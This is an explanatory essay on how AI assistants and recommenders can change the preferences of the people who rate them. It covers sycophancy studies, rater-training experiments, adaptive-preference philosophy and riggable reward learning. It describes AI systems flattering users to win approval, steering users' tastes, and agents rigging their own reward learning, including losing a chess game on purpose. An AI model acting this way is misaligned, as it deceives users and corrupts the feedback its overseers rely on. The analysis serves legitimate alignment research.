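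One possible explanation is that people can regret an action, but someone who has accepted a false belief doesn't know it is false. If so, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would discourage some kinds of harmful influence and reward others. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, and the researchers lacked data on how the same users would have rated different replies.

### The same people over several weeks

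A single conversation can't show whether people's standards keep changing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a flattering, neutral, or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal problems, on topics chosen because uncritical support could do harm.

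The table compares the flattering group with the neutral one. An effect size of 0.2, or a fifth of a standard deviation, usually counts as small.

| Outcome | Effect of flattery, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the assistant for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 0.20 lower | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | 0.719 |
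| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | 0.263 |

By the end of the study, people in the flattering group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but didn't spend less time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

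People in the flattering group felt more certain of their views than those in the challenging group, but not significantly more certain than those in the neutral group. Some of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' live chats may therefore exist because the critical version made people doubt themselves. The comparison is loose, because feeling certain of a view differs from feeling in the right about a quarrel.

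If flattery steadily lowered people's standards, we might expect their ratings of an unchanged assistant to rise. People rated the flattering assistant as more helpful than the neutral one, but neither this rating nor their mood after the conversations improved over the three weeks. The only increase was in how understood they felt by the assistant, and this also rose with the neutral version, though more slowly. This is mild evidence against a rapid change in standards. But people discussed different problems in different sessions, and the assistant's novelty may have been wearing off.

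Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three versions without labels. About 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their approval would be a poor guide for a company that wanted to improve the advice.

A longer study found a clearer change in what people want, though it didn't vary flattery. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, randomly assigned to personal topics, non-personal topics, or topics of their own choice. In the personal group, the share who would talk to an AI about personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would talk to a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Neither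 share changed much in the non-personal group.

All of these people used ChatGPT, so the study shows the effect of personal conversations, not the effect of having an assistant. It relied on what people said they would do. The 981 were also more persistent than the full group of 2,539 who enrolled, since the researchers excluded many for missing sessions or surveys.

Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments suggest how an assistant could raise its ratings without improving its replies. Participants said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Those who had wanted an AI and got one gave the highest ratings. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI found it less empathetic than people who had wanted an AI did, although its replies showed no difference in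 empathy on an automated check. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

Talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one, and people who choose an AI rate it higher. If choosing an AI causes the higher ratings, an assistant's ratings could rise with use even if its replies stayed the same. The experiments don't establish this, because people who choose an AI may differ from others in many ways.

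Some of the shift may also come from people learning how good the assistant is. After the conversation, people rated the AI's emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Someone who finds an assistant better than they expected has changed their opinion of it, but may still be judging it by the same standard.

### How to detect a changed standard

Ordinary ratings can't show whether a stable assistant satisfies its users or has changed what satisfies them, because users rate only the current assistant's replies. Researchers could add a version of the test suggested for Netflix in the last section to Ibrahim and colleagues' design. Participants would rate a fixed set of candid and flattering replies to the same problems, without knowing their source, before they first used the assistant and again some months later. A control group would do the same without using the assistant.

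The change in the judge is then

(later rating − first rating) with the assistant − (later rating − first rating) without it.

Suppose ratings of the flattering replies rise from 4.0 to 5.0 among the assistant's users and from 4.0 to 4.2 in the control group. The assistant has shifted its users' ratings by 0.8 points. If the shift is zero but ratings of the assistant's own replies have risen, the assistant has probably become better at meeting people's existing standard.

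The researchers would have to follow everyone, including people who stop using the assistant. Suppose half of 1,000 users give flattering replies a 3 and the other half give them a 5, for an average of 4. If 250 of the users who gave a 3 leave, the average among those who remain rises to 4.33, although nobody has changed their mind.

A shift of 0.8 points could still reflect learning or missing information. To check for learning, the researchers could tell the control group what regular users had found out about the assistant and see whether the difference between the groups shrinks. To check for missing information, they could tell users what the assistant had left out, such as the sister's side of the quarrel or the failed booking, and ask for new ratings. If the shift remained after both checks, it would be much better evidence that the users' standard had changed.

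The researchers could also ask the sister whether the two had made up. Her answer wouldn't depend on how the user had come to rate replies, though it wouldn't settle what the user ought to value.

Finally, some participants should stop using the assistant and rate the fixed replies again a few months later. If the shift fades, a company could collect more trustworthy ratings from people who have taken a break. If it lasts, it will also affect the ratings these people give to other companies' assistants, including candid ones.

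## Teaching people to answer as a preference model expects

The developers of a chat assistant may unintentionally influence its raters while training it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed how people compared options so that their answers would fit the formula a learning algorithm assumes. This is probably the most harmless way to make people fit a model, because the researchers had fixed in advance what counted as good.

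### Two models of how people compare paths

A preference model is a formula for how likely someone is to prefer one option to another, given the rewards each brings. The Bradley-Terry model does this for two single answers. When each option is a series of actions, such as part of a delivery route, the formula also needs a rule for scoring the whole series.

The most common rule uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards along the path shown. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which is how much the path gives up compared with the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results,

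regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)],

where V* is the highest total reward still obtainable from a position.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. One path takes it three moves closer, and the other takes it three moves further away but has a coin on the last square.

| | Path toward the destination | Path toward the coin |
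|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Best reward still obtainable | 48 | 42 |
| Best possible total | 45 | 40 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a probability. The partial-return model predicts that people choose the coin path 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they choose the path toward the destination 99% of the time.

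An algorithm that assumes the wrong preference model infers the wrong values from people's answers. If people choose the first path because of where it leads, a partial-return algorithm assigns the three moves themselves a higher value than three moves and a coin.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted the preferences of people trained in neither rule better than the partial-return model did. On 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, where pure guessing would give 0.69. A developer could adopt the regret model, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that any model leaves some gap between its predictions and people's answers, and that developers may have reasons to want answers that follow a particular model, such as partial return, which is simpler to learn from. They therefore tried to get people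 to answer as a chosen model expects.

### Three ways to change the answers

Participants first learned to drive a van around a grid. They lost 1 point per move on ordinary road, 2 per move on brick road, and 1 for a roadblock, and they gained 1 for a coin. Reaching the destination earned them 50 points, while hitting a sheep lost them 50 and ended the trip. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

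The researchers had set the rewards, so they could work out which path was better under each model. They also had an algorithm learn a reward function from the answers alone, then checked whether a van following it would drive nearly as well as possible under the true rewards.

The simplest intervention displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. This could only be a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires knowing the reward that the algorithm is supposed to learn.

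In the second, the researchers taught people one of the rules. Participants practised calculating the relevant score, worked through an example, and compared practice pairs with feedback. The partial-return group also learned what not to do, such as choosing a path because the van might score more later. The researchers then asked this group which path had the highest "score so far", and the regret group which had the highest "biggest possible final score". These questions are closer to arithmetic than to asking what someone prefers.

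The third intervention changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often the intended model picked the same path as the participants. The researchers judged the effect on the learned reward from graphs of how often that reward led to near-optimal driving.

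| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention / control) | Fit in control group | Fit after intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
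| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Displaying the score and training people on the same task both had clear effects. Changing a few words also moved people toward partial return, but by less, and had no significant effect for regret, which people already followed fairly closely.

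Most of these groups were small, with nine or ten people each in the training and question experiments. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual answers, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The researchers also removed many participants who had misunderstood the task: 19 of 49 in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

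### When a better fit taught a worse reward

Training people in partial return raised the fit by almost 22 points, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a weakness that Knox and colleagues had already proved in the partial-return model.

Suppose we add 2 points to the reward for every move. Two three-move paths would each gain 6 points, so the difference between them stays the same, and so do the predictions about which one people prefer. But an ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the van does best by driving forever without reaching its destination. Comparisons between paths of equal length can't rule out this reward, however faithfully people apply the rule.

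Comparisons in which one path ends early can rule out a reward function that adds extra points at every step, because the shorter path collects those points fewer times. Only 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons between a path that reached the destination early and one that didn't end, the partial-return algorithm learned good rewards more often.

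The algorithm also learned well from the people trained to answer by regret, even though their answers followed a different rule from the one it assumed. This may be because regret-based answers contain information about the whole trip, which the algorithm can include in its estimate of each move. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't tested this.

Training in regret did not carry over to a second task, in which people steered a spaceship through a grid with different rewards. The researchers suspect mental fatigue. The regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. Both ratings are near the easy end, so fatigue may not fully explain the result. The control group was also already at 72.9%, which left less room for improvement. Oddly, the learned reward improved even though the fit did not.

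A further experiment with 10 people per group added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Luck now mattered, so the researchers could separate regret from a third model, change in expected return, which judges a path by how things turned out. Buying a winning lottery ticket, for example, scores well on this model and badly on regret. To encourage people to answer according to the third model, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved significantly toward regret instead. Rewording a question to improve the fit to one model may also change people's answers in other ways.

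### Why the influence was harmless

The training changed the people judging under the test proposed earlier for chat assistants, because random groups gave systematically different answers when they compared the same 500 pairs of paths. The interventions changed how people expressed a preference between paths, but a coin was still worth 1 point and the destination 50 whichever rule people had learned, so the same driving was still good.

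Participants' own opinions support this reading. After the experiment, the researchers asked them how often they had agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3, but the partial-return group averaged only 4.2. Many people in the partial-return group were apparently following a rule they didn't fully agree with.

Participants had little at stake because they received a flat payment whatever the van's score. The "true reward" was therefore a set of rules they had agreed to play by. The study assumes that these rules still applied during training, which is reasonable for a game, and the researchers tested participants' knowledge of the game afterwards. But they didn't measure whether training can leave someone's own values unchanged.

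They also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people more about the game. If so, the best-informed group should have fitted both models best, but in the three main experiments each group fitted its own intended model best. The researchers could check this only because they knew the true rewards and could calculate each model's predictions from them.

### When nobody knows the true reward

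Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why this check is so hard to replace. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

π = p(R).

In the van experiments, the researchers held R fixed and changed p. But when a household starts giving curry more thumbs up, we don't know whether R or p has changed. The household may like curry more (a new R), or it may have started using the thumb to mean "arrived on time" (a new p).

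Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so more data or a more accurate model wouldn't help identify the reward function. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because the competing explanations can be about equally complex. For example, a household that hates curry and always presses the wrong button gives the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one that loves curry and presses the right one.

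We reject the first description because of what we assume about people, since nothing in the ratings rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a value learner needs such assumptions. The survey of the van drivers also relied on the assumption that people report their disagreement honestly. A similar survey could give a company useful evidence about its raters, but it would be less informative if the company's influence had also changed what the raters agree with.

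Outside the laboratory, people may also have no settled preference to protect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot. They think people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but often lack them on questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

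Someone with no view on whether a neutral reply about politics is "helpful" could learn from a training session that helpful means informative. Their answers would then be consistent and easy to predict, but the training would have given them a preference rather than changed how they express one they already had.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give the same answer at different times and to differently worded questions. This should identify many random answers, but a well-trained rater would pass. They acknowledge that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will also look perfectly reliable, even if the developers meant something else.

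A company can also raise agreement without changing how anyone answers, by dropping raters who contradict themselves. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could justify their exclusions by pointing to the rules of the game. Judgments of harm have no such rules to check them against, so the majority verdict of more consistent raters isn't necessarily more accurate.

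### What rising agreement can mean

Suppose a dinner app predicted 70% of a household's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings correctly last year and predicts 90% this year. The app may have become a better model of the household. The household may have become better informed, for instance by learning what the app's "spicy" label means, so its ratings now reflect its tastes more accurately. Or the household may have become easier to predict because it now bases its ratings on the app's match score.

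The company could partly separate these explanations by collecting ratings of the same dishes in both years, as in the test for chat assistants. It would then test both years' models on those ratings, leaving out any that either model had trained on. If the new model also predicts last year's ratings at 90%, the model has improved. If the old model predicts this year's ratings at 90%, the household has moved toward the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments follow the logic of the second test, since they keep the preference model fixed and compare people with and without the intervention.

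The company can't tell from this comparison whether the household has become better informed or merely more predictable, because either change could raise the old model's score to 90%. To find out, it would need information about the household's tastes from a source other than the ratings, and it would have to judge whether the household has good reason to accept a change in its tastes.

A stable model gives the company even less to go on, because comparing its last two versions reveals nothing.

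In the van example, suppose everyone learns the partial-return rule perfectly and all the paths they compare have the same length. A reward function that gives the van 1 point for every ordinary move then fits their answers exactly as well as the true one. If the algorithm starts with this reward function, retraining can't improve the fit, so the function stays the same and the van never delivers anything.

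## When people come to prefer what they are offered

In the van experiments, the researchers set the rewards themselves, so they could tell when people's answers would teach the van to drive badly. A company with satisfied users has no known rewards to check against, so it has to decide how far their satisfaction shows that its product is good for them. Philosophers and economists had already asked this question about governments and contented citizens.

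### The fox and the grapes

In a fable by Aesop, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fox to question the utilitarian idea that a society should judge its choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone fences off the vine, the fox loses nothing by that measure, because he no longer wants the grapes. But as Elster points out, the fox thinks them sour only because he is sure he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for the fence.

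Elster calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted in this way to what is available. In his preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton explains that if people's wants can adapt without limit, they will be satisfied whatever a government does, so the government can't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. The user in the two-topic model was likewise perfectly satisfied at either extreme.

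Holton also notes that the fox in the fable makes a factual mistake, because the grapes aren't sour. A fox who stopped wanting them would make no mistake, and better information could not change his preference.

Elster's test therefore concerns how a preference arose. A fox who avoids grapes because they once made him ill may behave exactly like the fox in the fable, but nothing is wrong with his preference.

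### Adaptation, planning and learning

People can also fit their wants to their options deliberately, which Elster calls character planning. A Stoic does this when he trains himself to want only what he can have. Elster thinks such planning can support a person's autonomy, whereas adaptation undermines it.

Adaptation is hard to distinguish from planning, because both changes start from a belief about what is available. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways of distinguishing them in Elster's work and rejects them all. Elster describes adaptation as purely causal, but planning has causes too. He also says that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but so does getting hungry, which doesn't threaten autonomy.

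Elster also suggests that drives produce adaptation, while planning follows from "meta-preferences", or preferences about what to prefer. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. If this meta-preference changes her preference, we would hardly call her more autonomous, since her upbringing produced the meta-preference.

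Colburn himself argues that adaptation involves covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. Viewers who learn of the trick may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may regard the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the trick alone no longer explains a preference they sincerely hold. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it because he can't reach them.

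In learning, unlike in adaptation or planning, the person finds out something about the options themselves. One way to tell learning from adaptation is to bring the missing option back. If someone lowers the vine and the fox eats the grapes, he had only adapted. If he had learned that grapes make him ill, he would leave them alone. A dinner app could run this test by putting the household's old lentil soup back on the menu for a few months. If the household returned to its old rating, it had probably adapted. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because adaptation can persist after the option returns.

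### People content with very little

According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" narrowly, for an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. This excludes someone who has never heard of the thing, because they don't feel that discomfort. Others use the term more broadly, for people who feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant.

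The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have lived in poverty for so long that they have learned to hope for little. He pointed out that people in the Indian state of Kerala reported much more illness than people in Bihar, although they lived considerably longer. He thought this was because people with more schooling and better medical care are more likely to recognise an illness and report it. A health ministry that relied only on reported illness would send more money to Kerala, even though Bihar needed it more.

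Sen's standard is capability, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, such as whether they can read or live a long life. He left the choice of capabilities to public discussion rather than have philosophers fix a list.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment, and argues that governments owe every citizen a minimum level of each. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of themselves as malnourished, and they weren't angry about their situation. After a government programme taught them about their conditions, they began to demand clean water and a health visitor.

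Sen's standard lets people decide what matters, but the people discussing it may also have lowered their hopes. Nussbaum's list avoids this problem, but someone has to write it and defend it to people who disagree.

Nussbaum's example is also awkward for anyone who distrusts influence itself, because the programme changed the women who were judging it. Without the programme, they would have stayed content, so a counterfactual anchor would return their earlier contentment.

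### In defence of adapted preferences

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many of the preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. A pianist who fails to become a soloist, for example, may come to love teaching. If we discounted that love because her limits had shaped it, we would be advising her to keep longing to be a soloist.

Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If the pianist reflects on her love of teaching and endorses it, she has reason to act on it. He admits that the standard needs more work. Someone can reflect carelessly and endorse something irrational, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

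Critics who disregard this appraisal risk paternalism. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, cites growing evidence that disabled people report welfare as high as other people's, and sometimes higher. An observer who calls these reports adaptive can dismiss the people who know most about living with a disability. The observer's own view may also be an adaptation to living without a disability.

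A company that overrode its users' stated tastes for their own good would face the same charge. Nussbaum replies that governments should guarantee capabilities without forcing anyone to use them. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but the person fasting has the option to eat. Similarly, a dinner app could keep mild dishes easy to find without serving them to a household that asks for curry.

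### If every preference has been influenced

The best argument for accepting a stable point goes beyond Bruckner's. Suppose an app has given a household its taste for curry. The household's earlier taste for lentil soup came from parents, local shops and advertising, none of which it chose either. If influence disqualifies the taste for curry, it also disqualifies the taste for soup, and the company has nothing to learn from. So the company should serve the household's present taste, which at least belongs to the people who will eat the dinner.

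Plenty of evidence supports the premise. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that hunger changes how patient people are, and that more people favour a medical treatment when its results are described as survival rates instead of death rates. People also often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with.

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are problematic.

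The argument refutes the view that influence alone disqualifies a preference. But it doesn't show that satisfaction is good evidence of a person's interests, because an influence can make approval uninformative even when the preference it shaped is genuine.

Suppose a company thinks a curry-heavy menu is equally likely to be good or bad for a household in the long run. If households the app hasn't influenced approve of 80% of good menus and 30% of bad ones, approval raises the probability that the menu is good from 50% to 73%. If, after months with the app, households approve of 95% of good menus and 90% of bad ones, approval raises the probability only to 51%, so the company learns almost nothing from it even though it sees more approval than before.

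The same reasoning applies to influences that have nothing to do with AI. A child who has eaten only sausages will probably approve of sausages, but that approval is weak evidence that they are good for the child. The household's old taste for soup may be no better as evidence than its new taste for curry. The company therefore has a reason to look for other evidence, such as the household's health or its reaction to dishes it hasn't tried, but not to trust the curry ratings more.

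Once the household loves curry, taking it away may make the household worse off, so its present taste matters for tonight's dinner. But the satisfaction of people who have already changed can't settle the separate question of whether the company should have cultivated that taste, or should cultivate it in the next household.

### Does the kind of influence matter?

If influence is everywhere, one could reply that only some kinds are objectionable. Covert influence, in Colburn's sense, is a good candidate because cases that look alike in the ratings can differ in whether the influence was covert.

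A household can say "we like curry because we've eaten it so often" and go on liking it, so the effect of repeated servings isn't covert. It would be odder to say "we enjoyed tonight's curry because the screen said 90%", and harder still for someone who has quarrelled with a sister to say "I was in the right because the assistant's training rewarded it for agreeing with me". The last two influences probably work only while people don't notice them.

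A company could check by telling a random half of its users how the app affects their ratings, then comparing the two halves. If the informed users rated high-scoring dishes lower than the other users did, the score had been influencing them covertly. If they didn't, they might have good reasons for their ratings or might have made up reasons afterwards, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two.

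Colburn's condition also doesn't cover many cases in which people know what shaped their preferences. An app can narrow a household's tastes through repeated servings that everyone knows about. Someone in lasting poverty may know exactly why she has stopped hoping for more. Colburn claims that independence requires the absence of covert influence, but leaves open whether it requires anything else. To object to these cases, we need a standard like Sen's or Nussbaum's, based on what people can do rather than how their wants arose.

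### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Nora Ammann's *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* applies a test of this kind to AI. Ammann calls a change in values illegitimate if it significantly impedes the person's ability to determine the change for themselves and to correct its course. If a household takes a month of Sichuan cooking lessons to find out whether it could come to love the food, and can stop at any time, its tastes may change a great deal, but the change is legitimate.

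Ammann thinks recommender systems change users' preferences illegitimately. Users play no active part in the change, and the order of recommendations and the pull of compelling content make it harder for them to change course. She expects AI assistants to do the same if they have to guess what people want. Even without malice, an assistant could improve its guesses by narrowing a person's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

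A company can test whether users are able to correct course by asking them to try to change what the app recommends and checking whether they succeed. Counting how often people use the controls isn't enough. A household whose taste has changed doesn't want to change it back, so at a stable point the controls may go unused whether or not they work.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Micah Carroll, whose simulations of recommender systems were discussed earlier, disputes the claim that such systems are optimized to make people predictable. He argues that most of them show whatever a user is most likely to engage with right now. Clickbait does well by that measure but may make the user less predictable later.

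Carroll distinguishes influence that a system is rewarded for, like that of the long-horizon recommender in his simulations, from accidental influence, like that of the short-horizon one. He thinks the narrowing of what people watch is mostly accidental. He is more worried about future assistants, which he expects developers to train on long-term goals. He thinks even a benevolent company would face this problem, because it doesn't know how to specify which changes in people's preferences are legitimate.

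Ammann largely agrees, but says the answer depends on where we draw the boundary around the system. Suppose a company compares two short-sighted recommenders. One happens to narrow people's tastes and keeps 2% more subscribers, so the company adopts it. Neither had an incentive to narrow anyone's tastes, but the company still chose the one that narrowed them. Repeated retraining rewards learning and not steering, but it protects users less if the company also picks its training methods by how many people stay.

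Carroll's distinction affects how well approval indicates whether people are better off. A process that searches for ways to raise approval will find some that make people easier to please without making anything better for them. Accidental influence doesn't tend to do this, so approval may remain a better indicator when influence is accidental.

### Can the limits on influence be measured?

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and propose five limits on how the systems do this. Their model tracks the state of the world, a person's preferences θ_t and the person's beliefs b_t, all of which can change at every step. The preferences have layers, from passing cravings through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within the limits. Kanwal and Tran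 express four of the limits as formulas and describe the fifth in words. The paper is a theoretical proposal without experiments.

"Epistemic integrity" is the easiest to measure. It requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow on average:

E[error(b_{t+1})] ≤ error(b_t).

For example, a user might think there is a 60% chance that their sister will accept an apology. After talking with a flattering assistant, the user lowers the estimate to 20%, but the sister accepts. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, rises from 0.16 to 0.64. One case proves little, but a company could ask many users such questions. It would need a control group, because people also forget things and pick up errors elsewhere. This measure doesn't cover moral questions, such as whether the user owes the sister an apology.

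"Bounded influence" compares the person's preferences under the system's policy π with their preferences under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is a measure of distance. The sum of these gaps over time must stay within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max. If the company can actually run the baseline, it can estimate the gap with a control group, as in the test for chat assistants.

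As written, however, the formula compares only average preferences. In the two-topic model, a monthly random draw and a proportional feed both kept a user's average taste at 0.55, so the gap between them is zero, even though the random draw eventually drove the user to one extreme. Comparing the full range of outcomes would show the difference. Kanwal and Tran also intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could move someone the whole permitted distance in one step.

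The test for "reflective endorsement" is whether people, looking back at the end, would have preferred some readily available alternative. A survey could measure this and would detect regret. But people would answer with the preferences they have at the end, which the system may have shaped. The fox would endorse leaving the grapes alone, and a household that had come to love curry would endorse the months of curry. Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could ask for endorsement over a period instead of at one date, which would help with regret that comes and goes.

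"Inner coherence" limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. A company could ask a household which dinners it craves and which fit its health goals, then measure how much the two sets of choices differ. The questions might partly create the preferences they are meant to measure, a problem Kanwal and Tran describe. A household could also improve its score by no longer caring about its health, because that would end the conflict.

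Only one of the five limits, "empowerment under uncertainty", has no formula. When a system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep the person's options open, including the ability to develop different wants. Researchers usually measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. Here they would also need to predict how the person's beliefs and preferences could develop, which makes this limit the hardest of the five to measure. A menu of 1,000 dishes offers little freedom to people who have come to like only three, so a rough substitute would be to count how many kinds of unfamiliar food a household can still enjoy.

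Even with perfect measurements, someone has to choose the tolerances and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The programme in Andhra Pradesh would make the women's beliefs more accurate, but it could exceed a tight influence budget if the baseline were a village without it. If the baseline were ordinary schooling about health and clean water, the same programme might hardly count as influence.

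## Learning from the judgment people would have given without the system

A baseline can limit how far a system moves people, and it can also determine what the system learns from them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns from the answers people would have given under a fixed reference policy, whatever the system actually does. Such a system can't change its goal by manipulating the answers, but someone has to choose the reference policy and find out what people would have said under it.

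### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function while already pursuing it. Their running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent, whose answer settles the question. Banking brings rewards more easily, so a child with the banker's reward function collects a reward of 10, and a child with the doctor's collects 1.

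Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If "banker" leads to more reward, a child who wants as much reward as possible will ask the mother. The child is then choosing the answer by choosing which parent to ask, even though it seems to be asking for advice.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. After a complete history h of actions and answers, the process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). Weighting the candidates by these probabilities gives an expected reward function e(h). The process is unriggable if the average

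Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π that the agent could follow, from any point in the history onward. The agent can still learn, but it can't expect its actions to push the result in a particular direction.

A process is uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition, that the right reward function is a fact about the world which the agent can only discover. Let μ stand for a possible world and η for a rule that says how likely each reward function is to be right in that world. Then

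P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's history affects only its beliefs about which world it is in, P(μ | h). The same child asking the same question can have any of three kinds of learning process, depending on what the parents might say.

| What the child believes about the parents | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable, but influenceable |
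| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When all four combinations are equally likely, either parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child gains nothing on average by choosing whom to ask. But the choice still matters when the parents disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of whichever career the chosen parent names, although the two conclusions can't both be right in the same world.

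A chess example shows why this gap matters. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

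### Worse by every standard

A riggable learner can also make a choice that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right.

| Action | Score by the banker's reward | Score by the doctor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher in both columns. The child asks the mother anyway, because her answer means the banker's reward will apply. The child ends up with 9 points instead of the 1 from asking the father.

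Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions makes the best policy do so. They also prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker sense, in that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a larger set of possible worlds, with the same expected reward function after every history.

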